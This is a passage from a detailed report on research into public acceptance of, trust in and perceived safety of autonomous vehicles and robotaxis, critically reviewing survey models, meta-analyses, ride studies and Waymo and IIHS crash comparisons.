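The remaining factors include ease of use and facilitating conditions, whose path coefficients (0.082 and −0.095) were not statistically significant. These coefficients are expressed in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores spread. If two drivers give equal answers about everything except enjoyment, and one scores a standard deviation higher on that, the model predicts that this driver's intention will be about half a standard deviation higher. The same gap in usefulness would raise predicted intention by only a tenth of a standard deviation.

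Enjoyment and usefulness had almost the same simple correlation with intention (0.73 and 0.72), so the coefficients don't show that enjoyment matters more than four times as much as usefulness. The coefficients differ so much because drivers who expected the car to be enjoyable also tended to expect it to be useful (a correlation of 0.75), and the method divides their shared association with intention between the two.

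With only two predictors, the coefficient for enjoyment is (0.73 − 0.75 × 0.72) ÷ (1 − 0.75²), or 0.43, and the same calculation gives 0.39 for usefulness. If the correlation between usefulness and intention had been 0.75 instead of 0.72, usefulness would have had the larger coefficient, 0.46 compared with 0.38. Structural equation models also correct for noise in the answers, which pushes the correlations between attitudes closer to 1 and makes the coefficients even more sensitive to small differences in the correlations.

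### The L3Pilot survey in 17 countries

The largest analysis of this kind is *Global drivers and barriers to the public acceptance of autonomous vehicles* (Saravanos, 2026). It covers 18,603 drivers in 17 countries on five continents, recruited through online panels, and leaves out people who almost never drive. Despite its title, it concerns only Level 3 cars, whose drivers must be ready to take over. L3Pilot collected the answers in 2019 and 2020, and the European drivers in the 2020 study make up roughly half of the sample.

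Usefulness was the strongest predictor of intention (path coefficient 0.382), followed by social influence (0.331) and enjoyment (0.185). Ease of use (0.054) and facilitating conditions (0.028) added little. Together with age, gender and experience of driver-assistance systems, the five attitudes explained 82.7% of the variance in intention.

Saravanos also calculated total effects on intention, which include indirect effects through other factors. Enjoyment, for example, has a direct coefficient of 0.185. It also predicts usefulness (0.389), which predicts intention (0.382), and the product of those two coefficients adds 0.149. Small effects through ease of use bring the total to 0.352. Saravanos concluded that social influence, which has by far the largest total effect (0.825), affects intention most.

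This conclusion depends on the model's assumption that social influence affects each of the other four attitudes and that none of them affects it. The total effect of an attitude in that position includes its indirect effects through the others, so it is close to the attitude's simple correlation with intention. Usefulness and enjoyment correlate with intention about as strongly as social influence does, so either would have had a total effect of around 0.8 if the model had started with it instead.

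Age had a coefficient of only −0.023 in the model, although it divides opinion more than any other characteristic in polls. The coefficient compares older and younger drivers who agree about how useful, enjoyable and socially acceptable the car would be. Older drivers tend to rate the car lower on such measures, so those ratings already account for most of the age difference. The sample also included only drivers aged 69 or younger.

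The model explained 82.7% of the variance, but it did less well when Saravanos used it to predict the answers of people whose data he had held back. Its average error was 0.676, compared with 1.148 for giving everyone the average answer and 0.649 for a simpler linear model without the theory's latent variables and the links between them. The theory may be a reasonable description of what people think, but in this test it did not predict their answers better than the simpler model.

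### Pooling the studies

In the meta-analysis *What drives people to use automated vehicles?*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2021) pooled 36 studies to fit a version of TAM with trust and perceived risk added. Trust contributed most to acceptance, followed by usefulness, perceived risk and ease of use. Trust also came first in every subgroup they examined: Europe, Asia and America, full and partial automation, and young and middle-aged people. Perceived risk remained significant only in the American, full-automation and middle-aged groups, where ease of use was not significant.

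Gopinath and Narayanamurthy (2022), in *Early bird catches the worm!*, combined 65 studies with 37,076 participants. They found that the critical predictors of intention to use an AV were usefulness, attitude, trust, safety, enjoyment and social influence, and that several of the links varied with the level of automation, culture and who would own the vehicle. "Attitude" here means how favourably people view using an AV, so its link with intention is unsurprising.

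*User acceptance of autonomous vehicles* (Chen, Slade and colleagues, 2025) is the meta-analysis with the most studies, 107, and also includes 20 in-depth interviews. Usefulness and trust remained important, while ease of use and people's sense of being able to use the vehicle had weak effects. Loss of autonomy, loss of personal control and informational social influence were also important. Informational social influence means treating other people's opinions and experiences as evidence, whereas social influence in UTAUT2 is about approval. For example, a neighbour who rides in a robotaxi every week without trouble may persuade someone to use one without caring whether they do. The finding on control also agrees with the responses of the British drivers who said they trusted their own judgement over the car's.

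In *Users' acceptance of private automated vehicles*, Kaye, Somoray and colleagues (2021) reviewed 35 articles on privately used vehicles from Level 3 to Level 5. Usefulness, ease of use, social approval and trust all correlated positively with intention to use the vehicles. People who knew more about AVs tended to be less inclined to use them. This finding is relevant to information campaigns, although it doesn't show that learning about AVs puts people off.

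Ease of use is a weak predictor of acceptance almost everywhere, probably because people expect an automated car to be easy to use. In the eight-country survey, 71% agreed that a Level 3 car would be easy to use, while only 28% planned to buy one. A belief that most people share cannot explain much of the variation in acceptance. The belief may also be mistaken, since the hard part of using a Level 3 car is taking back control, which the statements about ease did not mention.

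### Why the rankings differ

Trust ranks first among the predictors in the 36-study meta-analysis but is absent from the 17-country analysis, because Saravanos used UTAUT2 without it, although the L3Pilot questionnaire included statements about trust. Nordhoff, Calvert and colleagues (2026), in *User Acceptance of AI in Transport*, added trust to the model in a later L3Pilot survey of 9,339 drivers in nine countries, carried out in February 2021, and it ranked third, behind usefulness and social influence. Leaving trust out therefore explains only part of the disagreement. The level of automation cannot explain the rest, since Zhang and colleagues found that trust ranked first for partial automation as well.

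The three L3Pilot analyses disagree with each other too, although all of them concern Level 3 cars and use versions of the same theory.

| Path coefficient for intention | Eight countries, 2019–20 | Seventeen countries, 2019–20 | Nine countries, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 0.107 | 0.382 | 0.360 |
| Social influence | 0.393 | 0.331 | 0.297 |
| Enjoyment | 0.496 | 0.185 | 0.058 |
| Trust | not in the model | not in the model | 0.245 |
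| Ease of use | 0.082 (not significant) | 0.054 | not in the model |
| Facilitating conditions | −0.095 (not significant) | 0.028 | 0.031 |

Enjoyment was the strongest predictor of intention in the eight-country analysis but added almost nothing to the prediction in the nine-country one. Its simple correlation with intention was almost the same in both surveys, at 0.73 in one and 0.72 in the other. The results differed because the two analyses combined enjoyment with different sets of attitudes and used different statements to measure each attitude.

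Results depend heavily on which statements are used to measure each factor. In the eight-country analysis, usefulness meant only safety and comfort, because the researchers dropped the statements about daily life. Saravanos kept two of those, including "I assume that a conditionally automated car would be useful in my daily life". His measure of social influence also kept a statement that the respondent would recommend the car to others, which reflects the respondent's own enthusiasm more than other people's opinions. That statement correlated at 0.77 with intention, so it probably made social influence look more important than it is. In the nine-country study, social influence meant prestige and pride in owning the car.

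The wording of the questions may also have weakened the results for trust. The nine-country study measured trust by how strongly people disagreed with two negative statements, that they would be suspicious of the cars and that they would feel hesitant about using them. Answers to negative statements often correlate less strongly with the rest of a questionnaire, because people misread the statements or tend to agree with any statement. In the earlier survey, a positive statement about trusting the car for everyday travel was among the statements most closely related to the other answers.

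Studies may also rank the predictors differently because respondents differ in their experience of the vehicle. For her doctoral thesis, *User Acceptance of Automated Vehicles in Public Transport*, Nordhoff (2020) studied automated shuttles in Berlin and in Trikala, Greece. In a UTAUT analysis, enjoyment was the strongest predictor of intention to use them, ahead of usefulness and social influence. In another of her studies, the strongest predictor was whether the shuttle fitted people's existing travel routines. Someone choosing a shuttle from the station weighs different things from someone imagining a car they might buy, so there is no reason to expect the same ranking for both.

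### One attitude or several

De Winter and Nordhoff (2022), in *Acceptance of conditionally automated cars*, raised a more basic problem, which is that people may simply like or dislike the idea of the car rather than hold separate views about usefulness, enjoyment and social approval. They looked for the smallest number of underlying factors that could account for the answers to 41 statements from the 17-country L3Pilot survey. A single factor explained 55% of the variance, and no other factor explained more than 4%. The statements most closely tied to it included "I intend to use a conditionally automated car in the future" and one about the car being useful in daily life, although the models treat usefulness as a cause of the intention to use.

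If they are right, explaining 82.7% of the variance in intention is less impressive than it seems, because the model is largely predicting one expression of liking from several others. Saravanos acknowledged the overlap. On a standard measure, where 1 would mean that two attitudes are indistinguishable, usefulness and intention scored 0.966, and social influence and intention scored 0.950. The stricter convention sets the limit at 0.90. He advised against reading much into small differences between the coefficients for usefulness, social influence and enjoyment.

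Some evidence does suggest that these attitudes are separate. All of Saravanos's scores stayed below 1, even allowing for sampling error, and every statement correlated best with the attitude it was meant to measure. De Winter and Nordhoff themselves extracted six sensible factors, such as safety and trust, social influence and data privacy, although the factors correlated with each other at 0.54 to 0.82. They left out four statements about concerns, such as malfunctions causing accidents, which did not correlate strongly with the rest. They attributed the weak correlations to the negative wording. But a person can reasonably like the idea of the car and still worry that it will crash, in which case liking and worry are separate attitudes.

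The overlap may also shrink as people get to know the cars. The respondents were rating a car that none of them could buy, and it is hard to hold separate opinions on the comfort, convenience and reliability of a car one has never seen. De Winter and Nordhoff thought the correlations might be weaker among people rating a real product they had already encountered. A meta-analysis they cite, covering hundreds of studies of other technologies, found weaker correlations between the UTAUT attitudes, from 0.28 to 0.60.

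### One questionnaire, one moment

In nearly all these studies, people report their beliefs and their intentions in the same questionnaire, within a few minutes. Some respondents agree with whatever they read, some want to appear open to new technology, and some click through quickly to collect a reward, which in the L3Pilot surveys was usually worth about a euro. All three tendencies make answers about beliefs and intentions correlate, regardless of what people think about the cars.

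De Winter and Nordhoff tested how much careless answering matters by comparing respondents who finished the questionnaire in less than 10 minutes with those who took more than 20. The single factor explained 60% of the variance among the fast respondents and 49% among the slow ones. So careless answering inflates the links between attitudes, but they remain strong among people who took their time. Researchers can limit this effect through survey design and screening. In the nine-country study, Nordhoff and colleagues shuffled the order of the statements and removed people who had finished too quickly or given the same answer throughout.

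A meta-analysis averages out chance differences between samples, but it does not remove a bias that most of the studies share. Self-reports are one possible source of such bias, and 31 of the 35 articles that Kaye and colleagues reviewed relied on them.

A single questionnaire also cannot show what causes what. In the eight-country model, enjoyment affects perceived usefulness, with a coefficient of 0.677, on the reasoning that people who enjoy something come to see it as useful. In the nine-country model, usefulness affects enjoyment, with a coefficient of 0.852, on the reasoning that beliefs come before feelings. Nordhoff was the lead author of both papers. The data could not show which direction is right, because the correlation between two answers is the same whichever one came first. Intention could even come before belief, if someone who wants a new car then persuades themselves that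 they need it.

Researchers in this field generally know that their results show associations and not definite causal effects. Saravanos said so about his own findings and called for studies that follow the same people over time. Yet he also described usefulness, social approval and enjoyment as practical ways to raise acceptance, which would work only if changing them changed people's intention to use the car. An experiment could test this by showing randomly assigned groups different messages, one about time saved and another about satisfied neighbours, and comparing how much more willing each group became to use the car. If a general liking for the technology explains all the answers, convincing people that the car is useful might not change their intentions.

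### From intention to use

TAM and UTAUT2 are meant to explain use, but most AV studies measure only intention. Even within one questionnaire, answers depend on how close the question is to a real decision. In the eight-country survey, 60% agreed that they would use a Level 3 car if they had access to one, 44% intended to use one in the future and 28% planned to buy one when it became available. Nordhoff and colleagues noted that the last figure may understate interest, because some people may have rejected the statement after just buying a car or because they couldn't afford another. Those reasons still matter for forecasting sales, since they keep interested people from buying.

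Robotaxi services let researchers study people who can actually choose an AV. Cai and Wang (2026), in *From Trial to Deployment*, surveyed travellers in Wuhan, where Apollo Go runs fully driverless taxis. They approached people at more than 40 pick-up and drop-off points in October 2024 and added an online survey in March 2025. Of the 336 people whose answers they kept, 60% had ridden in one of the taxis. Each respondent ranked four ways of making ten real journeys in the evening rush hour, with prices and times taken from live services. For one 4.7-kilometre trip, the robotaxi took 19 minutes and cost 10.42 yuan, an ordinary taxi 18 minutes and 12 yuan, and public transport 34 minutes and 2 yuan.

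About half of the respondents put the robotaxi first in at least five of the ten journeys. Cai and Wang used a structural equation model to explain how often each person did so. They reported that "cost sensitivity" was the strongest predictor (coefficient 0.79), followed by intention (0.29). A single factor combining trust and support for government policy had a negative coefficient.

These coefficients do not support a ranking. The t-value, an estimate divided by its standard error, should be about 2 or more for a result to count as significant. It was 0.44 for cost sensitivity and 0.42 for intention, so either effect could easily be zero. The predictors probably overlap too much to separate their effects with a sample of 336, which would also explain the odd suggestion that people who trust robotaxis choose them less often. The name "cost sensitivity" is misleading. The survey statement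 most closely tied to it was that the respondent would keep using robotaxis often even if they cost as much as taxis or slightly more. Unless the researchers reversed the scale, people who scored high were the least bothered by price.

The plain percentages from Wuhan are more informative. While 59% of respondents planned to use robotaxis regularly, only 36% would keep using them often if fares matched or slightly exceeded those of ordinary taxis. Cai and Wang described the fares at the time as heavily subsidised, so low prices may explain a good part of the intention to use robotaxis. The respondents' choices were also hypothetical, and many of them were recruited at robotaxi stops, where enthusiasts are easy to find.

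Whether people use autonomous vehicles also depends on circumstances other than their attitudes. Someone who scores high on every acceptance scale still cannot ride where no service runs, and a reluctant person may take a robotaxi late at night because nothing else is available. Nordhoff recommended that future studies follow acceptance over time and combine questionnaires with records of how often people use the vehicles. Operators already have such records because passengers book and pay through an app. If a company let researchers survey new customers before their first ride and then count their rides over the following year, the researchers could measure how well stated intentions predict use.

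## Trust, and how it changes with experience

Most research on trust in autonomous vehicles uses the definition from *Trust in Automation* (2004), John Lee and Katrina See's review of how people come to depend on machines. They defined trust as the attitude that a machine or person will help someone who is vulnerable reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain. A person watching a robotaxi on the news has nothing at stake, so their answer to a poll about trust is partly a guess about how they would feel riding in one.

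Lee and See also distinguished trust based on how well the machine performs, how it works, and what its makers intend. A passenger learns a good deal about performance from a ride but almost nothing about the makers' intentions.

Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir (2015) divided trust in automation into three kinds by where it comes from, and *Building Trust Profiles in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Avetisyan, Ayoub and colleagues, 2023) applies their scheme to cars. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation, which varies with age, culture and personality. Situational trust depends on the traffic, the task, and the person's mood and workload. Learned trust comes from what people know about the vehicle and what it does while they use it.

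A ride mostly affects learned trust, and has less effect on a person's general propensity to trust automation. For *TRUCE-AV* (2025), a dataset of trust and comfort ratings that people gave during automated drives, 28 participants rated this propensity before and after the study. The average rose from 3.24 to 3.37, a change small enough to be due to chance.

### Trust, reliance, liking and perceived safety

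Trust is an attitude, while reliance is behaviour. A passenger may rely on a robotaxi late at night because nothing else is running, and a driver who trusts an automated car may still prefer to steer it.

People also ride robotaxis for reasons that don't require much trust in how the car drives. Deng and He (2026), in *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis*, interviewed 18 robotaxi users in China, aged 19 to 29. One had paid seven or eight yuan for a trip that might cost 30 in an ordinary taxi. Others enjoyed choosing their own music or not having to talk to a driver.

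Perceived safety is how safe a person feels in a situation, and it depends on other road users as well as on the AV. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring User Needs in Fully Driverless Robotaxis*, recorded the comments of 30 people on their first ride. One passenger, surrounded by large vehicles, found it "a bit scary, like sandwich biscuits". That passenger could have felt the same in a car with a human driver they trusted.

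### Too much trust and too little

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. In March 2018 the safety driver of an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, relied on the car for much more than it could do. Her job was to watch the road and brake if the software failed, but she was looking at her phone, and the car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the driver's inattention and criticised Uber for doing too little about complacency, the tendency of people who supervise a reliable machine to stop watching it closely.

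One of Deng and He's participants had taken 67 robotaxi rides and still worried that the car might not recognise things in the dark. The leading Chinese robotaxis carry lidar, which measures distance with its own laser light and so works at night. Their cameras do need light, so her worry had some basis, but she probably trusted the cars less in the dark than their equipment warrants.

A demonstration that raises people's trust in an autonomous vehicle brings that trust closer to the vehicle's actual reliability only if they trusted it too little beforehand. Most trust studies do not check whether they did, because that would require measuring the vehicle's reliability as well as people's opinions of it.

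### Three ways to measure trust

Researchers most often measure trust by asking people to rate a set of statements. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *An Exploration of Users’ Trust in and Willingness to Pay*, averaged ratings of six statements, including "I would trust the decisions of an AV in most situations". Another, "If the traffic conditions are complex, I will not take an AV", is closer to reliance than to trust.

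To follow trust as it changes during a drive, researchers ask a single question repeatedly, because a long questionnaire would be impractical. Avetisyan and colleagues asked participants "How much do you trust the AV?" every 25 seconds, on a scale from 0 to 10. This method catches sudden drops in trust, but frequent questions may also make people look for reasons to change their answer.

Behaviour is the third measure of trust. Researchers record when drivers take back control, where they look and whether they do something else. French researchers divided 40 simulator drivers by their answers to a trust questionnaire and found that the trusting group watched the road less and spent more time on other activities. Taking over is harder to interpret, since people also do it when they are bored or when the system asks them to, and robotaxi passengers have no controls to take over.

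The measures don't always give the same result. Avetisyan and colleagues had 70 students take two 15-minute drives in a simulated Level 3 car, which alerted them to take over at hazards such as deer or a stopped bus. One group got eight valid alerts, another got four valid alerts and four false alarms, and a third got no alert for four of the eight hazards. The researchers then used an algorithm to sort participants into three clusters by personality, emotions, trust and the version of the car they had driven.

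The 23 "oscillators" had the highest trust scores before driving, with 0.67 for dispositional trust on a scale from 0 to 1, but their ratings fluctuated during the drives and averaged 0.61. The 31 "believers" began at 0.53 and averaged 0.69 during the drives, so the order of the two groups reversed. The remaining 16, the "disbelievers", had low scores both before and during the drives. The groups are less firmly established than their names suggest, because the clustering algorithm divides any set of people into as many groups as the researcher requests.

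Physical signals may not reliably show how safe people feel. In *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (2025), software that reads facial expressions did not detect when participants felt unsafe. Ratings of trust and discomfort, however, are closely related. In the *TRUCE-AV* data, people who trusted the system more reported much less discomfort. Trust may make people more comfortable, or people may give one general impression of the ride on both scales.

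Experience can also change how people interpret questionnaire statements. After the *TRUCE-AV* drives, participants agreed less with the statement "I have experience with similar automated systems", although they had just gained some experience. They had probably formed a clearer idea of what counts as similar. An increase in a trust score may likewise come partly from people interpreting the statements differently.

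### Riders compared with everyone else

Companies that run AVs often claim that people trust the vehicles once they have tried them. The most striking support comes from Pew's poll, in which 40% of riders but only 5% of other people were at least very comfortable with the idea. Riders made up about 5% of the 5,119 people Bishop describes, or roughly 256. With that many riders, the margin of error on the 40% is about six points either way, and a little more after weighting, so chance can't explain the gap.

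Self-selection might explain why riders are more comfortable with driverless cars than other people are. Of the roughly 345 people in the poll who were very comfortable with the cars, 102 had ridden in one, or 30%, compared with about 154 of the other 4,774, or 3%. If riding never changed anyone's mind, people who already liked the idea must have been about nine times as likely to try it. They surely were more likely, but 30% is a large share when Waymo served only six metropolitan areas. Riding probably did make some people more comfortable, although the poll can't show how many, and 60% of riders were still less than very comfortable.

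Guirado, Oum and colleagues (2026), in *Trust in the wild*, surveyed 811 residents of the San Francisco Bay Area, where robotaxis have been common for years. Among the 376 who had been passengers, 82% trusted AVs to be safe, compared with 43 to 45% of the pedestrians, cyclists and drivers who had not. Overall, 61% did, against a national rate of 13%. However, passengers were 46% of the sample, far more than their share of the population. If they had been 10% of the sample, with the same level of trust in each group, the overall figure would have been about 48%.

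That would still be well above the national rate, and so would the figure for non-passengers alone. Seeing the cars every day may build trust without a ride, but the Bay Area also attracts people who like new technology, as Guirado and colleagues acknowledge. Their more specific results are harder to explain by a general liking for technology. Fewer passengers (45%) than pedestrians and cyclists (63%) worried about a system malfunction, while about 55% of every group worried about unpredictable human behaviour. This is roughly what we would expect if passengers learn from their rides, since a ride gives them evidence about how the car drives but not about how other drivers will behave.

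In an American survey by J.D. Power, 47% of riders said they had gained trust, 51% said they had kept the high trust they started with, and 2% said they had lost trust, F&I Magazine reported. These answers rely on riders' memories of their earlier opinions, which tend to drift towards what they think now. People who had a bad first ride and never took another are also less likely to appear in a survey of riders.

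### Before and after a simulated ride

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by questioning the same people before and after they experience an AV. Three simulator studies did this, two of them by overlapping teams at the University of Pennsylvania.

In the earlier of the two, *Drive Right* (Qiao, Loeb and colleagues, 2022), 28 people steered a simulated car through five scenes and then watched automated-driving software handle the same ones. Thirteen of the 28 hit a jaywalking pedestrian, and 12 ran into the reckless car they were following. They used a game-style wheel and saw their car from the outside, which is unlike real driving, but the software's clean performance must still have looked impressive.

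In the later study, *Drive Right* (Qiao, Sun and colleagues, 2022), 36 people wore a virtual-reality headset that showed the view from the driver's seat. They could switch between driving themselves and letting the car drive. On the simulated highway, they could also choose whether the car drove cautiously, normally or aggressively.

The third study, in Florida, used a full car cab with a 180-degree view. Its 101 drivers, half of them 65 or older, experienced ten minutes of automated driving on quiet residential and suburban roads. The table compares these results with those from 30 robotaxi passengers whom Wang and colleagues questioned before and after a real ride. It gives each change as a percentage of the scale's full range.

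| What people experienced | Number | Trust, perceived risk or barriers | Intention to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching a simulated AV after driving the same scenes | 28 | Perceived risk down 23 | No change |
| Virtual-reality car with manual and automated modes | 36 | Trust up 12, perceived risk down 12 | Up 9 |
| Ten-minute automated drive in a cab simulator | 101 | Perceived barriers down 5 | Up 3 |
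| Forty-minute robotaxi ride | 30 | Trust up 12 | Up 12 among men, no significant change among women |

The results of the two Pennsylvania studies may differ because the 28 people in the earlier one had little room to increase their intention to use AVs. They began about three quarters of the way up the scale, while the 36 in the later study began at about two thirds and finished at three quarters. Participants in both were mostly in their twenties, and the later sample came largely from the university. The researchers also suggested that people felt no urgency to use a product they could not yet buy, even if they had become less afraid of it.

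The drop in perceived risk may not mean that participants judged risk more accurately, either. While preparing the 28-person study, Qiao and colleagues found that the software consistently failed at some manoeuvres, such as crossing the centre line to get round a stopped vehicle. They left these out of the demonstration because its purpose was to educate people and build trust, so participants judged the risk after seeing five successes and no failures.

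In the Florida study, the whole average gain came from women, whose acceptance score rose from 66 to 72 out of 100 while men's stayed at 68. In Guangzhou, willingness rose only among male riders, but this result is weaker because only ten women took part. The Florida study found no significant difference between age groups in how much scores changed, although the researchers concluded that older drivers' views changed the most. The older drivers' gain reached significance partly because there were 50 of them, compared with 17 in the middle-aged group.

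None of the four studies had a control group. Participants answered the same questions before and shortly after researchers showed them an AV, so demand effects could account for part of the gains. A group that watched an unrelated film between the questionnaires, or rode the same route with a human driver, would have shown how much of the change came from the AV.

### First rides on public roads

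Wang and colleagues (2024) took 30 people who had never been in an AV on a 15-kilometre trip through Guangzhou in Pony.ai robotaxis with nobody in the driver's seat. Trust rose by 0.74 points on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.34 to 1.13). The researchers proposed that operators offer a free or discounted first ride.

Three features of the study probably raised the figure. Two experimenters rode with participants, none of the cars failed, and the wording changed between questionnaires from "I would feel safe" to "I felt safe". A nervous person can agree that they felt safe on an uneventful trip without expecting to feel safe on the next one.

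Their 2025 study used the same kind of ride and tracked trust during it. Thirty passengers rated their trust from 1 to 7 every two minutes and explained any change. Trust rose steadily for 11 people, fell for one, stayed constant for two and went up and down for 16. A before-and-after comparison would have missed most of these changes.

Passengers gained trust when the car kept its distance, gave way to cyclists and pedestrians, or handled a complicated stretch of road, and lost it when the car did something they did not understand. One person's trust fell after a lane change, another's fell because the car did not slow down going downhill, and a third compared the car to a novice because it stayed in the middle lane. Most passengers who mentioned the car's cautious driving praised it, though some passengers would avoid the car when in a hurry.

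The screen that displays what the car has detected had mixed effects. One passenger was pleased to see a small motorcycle appear on it, and began checking it again when traffic got complicated. But over half of the comments about the screen were negative. Several people noticed that it drew bicycles and tricycles identically, so a display meant to show that the car detects things well can also show passengers its limits.

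People may come to trust autonomous vehicles (AVs) more without riding in one. Chang, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *The Formation of Trust in Autonomous Vehicles after Interacting with Robotaxis*, studied pedestrians at a zebra crossing without traffic lights, in an area where robotaxis operate. Their trust in AVs rose significantly after they crossed in front of the robotaxis.

These studies show that an uneventful first encounter tends to raise trust within an hour. To learn whether the increase lasts for months, or whether a tenth ride raises trust further, researchers need to follow the same people over repeated rides.

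### What riders say about repeated use

Interviews give less precise evidence of how trust changes over the longer term. Deng and He interviewed 18 people who had taken from one ride to more than 100, and took 22 rides themselves. Several participants became calmer after repeated rides without trouble. The man with more than 100 rides, all in Wuhan, worried at first that the car might run out of power or lose its signal, but stopped worrying when neither happened.

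About five months after the interviews, a cloud failure stranded Apollo Go cars across Wuhan. One participant's trust had sensibly grown with trouble-free rides, but even 100 such rides are compatible with trouble on up to 3 rides in 100, and are unlikely to reveal a fault that occurs once in 100,000. To judge the risk of rare failures, passengers have to rely on other people's records, as some participants did. One reasoned that the government would not allow the cars on the market unless they met a certain standard. Another was reassured by the city-by-city rollout, with safety staff aboard before the public was let in.

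Limits on where and when the cars operate could raise one rider's trust and lower another's. One participant felt safer because the cars kept to well-tested routes. Another noted that the service shuts down in extreme weather and concluded that the company gives up outside its comfort zone. A suspension is arguably a sign that the operator knows its limits, so his lower trust may match the service's actual reliability less well.

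A mistaken belief can also reassure riders. One woman trusted the process because she believed the car would not start until she fastened her seat belt. But on one of the researchers' own rides, the car reminded them to buckle up and then moved off before they had.

Unexplained behaviour worried riders most when they could do nothing about it. One participant did not understand a "sensor lost" message on the dashboard. Another sat for ten or twenty minutes while his robotaxi and an oncoming one each waited for the other to move. One of the researchers panicked when her car slowed abnormally and she could not find an emergency button. She eventually spotted a phone icon on the screen, and a remote operator stopped the car, but nobody told her what had gone wrong. Participants wanted explanations that fit the event, such as why the car had braked hard, instead of a stock phrase about complex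 traffic. Several also wanted a physical emergency button that would work without a network.

Everyone in the study had ridden within the previous six months, so it could not include people who had given up riding long before. The participants were also young. *Designing for Dignity while Driving* (2025) adds the perspective of blind and low-vision people, who already have to trust taxi drivers, support workers and strangers. One participant thought this was harder for sighted people, who seldom have to do it. But the participants' trust had limits, and small breaches could quickly undermine it.

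### After a failure

Small lapses during a ride usually do no lasting damage to passengers' trust. In the 2025 Guangzhou study, 12 passengers gave reasons for a fall in trust at some point, but only one person's trust declined over the whole trip. The drops were mostly reactions to awkward driving, and smooth driving soon restored trust.

Crashes in the news affect trust differently from first-hand experience, because most people who hear of them have no rides of their own to compare them with. The share of American drivers who told AAA they were afraid rose ten points, to 73%, around the time of the Tempe death, although a change in the survey's wording may explain part of the rise. The 2021 wave, which Qiao and colleagues cite, found 54% afraid and 32% unsure. Fear was lower by then, but with about a third of people unsure, it is hard to tell how many had regained trust and how many had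 only become unsure.

The next notorious crash, in October 2023, had no such effect. A human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about six metres. AAA's measure barely moved between January 2023 and January 2024; its 13-point jump had come before the crash. The collision may have had little effect on people who were already afraid, and a national sample contains few San Franciscans, who had the most reason to care.

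California suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks, and the company later admitted giving federal investigators a false report that left out the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business at the end of 2024. Lee and See's distinction helps explain why the false report was worse than a driving error. Engineers can correct a dangerous manoeuvre and passengers can see that the cars no longer do it, but smooth rides cannot show them that the company will be honest about its next crash.

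Lampinen notes in *Experience vs headlines* that defenders of the technology often answer such cases by pointing out that a computer never drives drunk or drowsy. That may be a good argument about average safety, but it does not address whether the operator is candid.

Warning people about the risks of AVs beforehand may limit how much their perceived risk rises when an AV makes errors. *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception* (2025) reports an experiment with about 70 people. One group received information that stressed the risks of AVs, another received reassuring information, and a control group received neither. Before seeing the AV drive, the warned group trusted it less than the control group did, and the reassured group trusted it more. When the AV then made errors, perceived risk rose more sharply in the control group than in the warned group.

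The researchers suggested that the warning had softened the effect of the errors. The warned group may also have already rated the risk as high, leaving less room for their ratings to rise. The reassured group tended to see less risk than the other two whether or not the car made errors. People ought to adjust their view of a car after watching it make mistakes, and reassurance seems to have made them slower to do so.

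## Perceived safety and the safety people demand

Perceived safety is how safe a person feels or judges a situation to be. Measured safety is based on records, such as crashes and injuries per mile, or on physical indicators, such as the gap between two vehicles. Perceived safety can be higher or lower than measured safety. A passenger may feel afraid in a car that almost never crashes, or feel safe with a driver who has been drinking.

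People's feelings about automated vehicles can also differ from their judgements of how safe they are. The questionnaire in *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* had participants rate whether automated vehicles could reduce traffic accidents and whether they would feel relaxed inside one. Someone who knows the crash statistics but hates being driven could completely agree that the vehicles would reduce accidents and still not feel at all relaxed in one.

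### How often robotaxis crash

Waymo publishes the most recent comparison with human drivers. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table gives the approximate numbers of crashes behind Waymo's published percentages.

| Crashes with | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Difference |
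|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% fewer |
| A serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% fewer |
| An injured pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% fewer |
| An injured cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% fewer |

Waymo takes its figures for human drivers from police records for the counties where it operates. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, since crowded districts have more crashes. It then raises the injury figure, because an estimated 32% of injury crashes involving human drivers are not reported to the police. Without that correction, the injury figure for human drivers would be about 700 and the reduction would be 74%.

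The figure for serious injuries is less certain because it depends on only three crashes. Allowing for chance, the true reduction could be from about 85% to 99%. Waymo also lists the severity of a crash as unknown if it cannot get the police report in time, so three may be an undercount.

Of the 183 injury crashes, 88 were front-to-rear collisions between vehicles. Human drivers would have had about 169 such collisions, so the reduction is only 48%. Drivers who share the road with Waymo's cars have the most reason to care about this type of crash, but the count ignores fault and does not show how often another driver hit a robotaxi from behind.

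Waymo has an obvious interest in these results. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, reported its own comparison in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers collected the crash reports that robotaxi companies filed with the federal government from 2021 to 2024. They found 736 crashes on public roads with the automation switched on, and judged that only 22% were serious enough for an ordinary driver to report to the police. IIHS removed minor crashes from the robotaxi total, whereas Waymo adds unreported crashes to the human total.

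Waymo had 64 police-reportable crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Injury crashes were 81% less frequent. Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where its cars had driven relatively little. These results depend on the researchers' judgement about which crashes people report. For example, they counted any crash in which an airbag deployed, but not one in which somebody complained of pain and then left. Even if they had missed as many crashes as they counted, Waymo's rate would still be 37% below that of human drivers.

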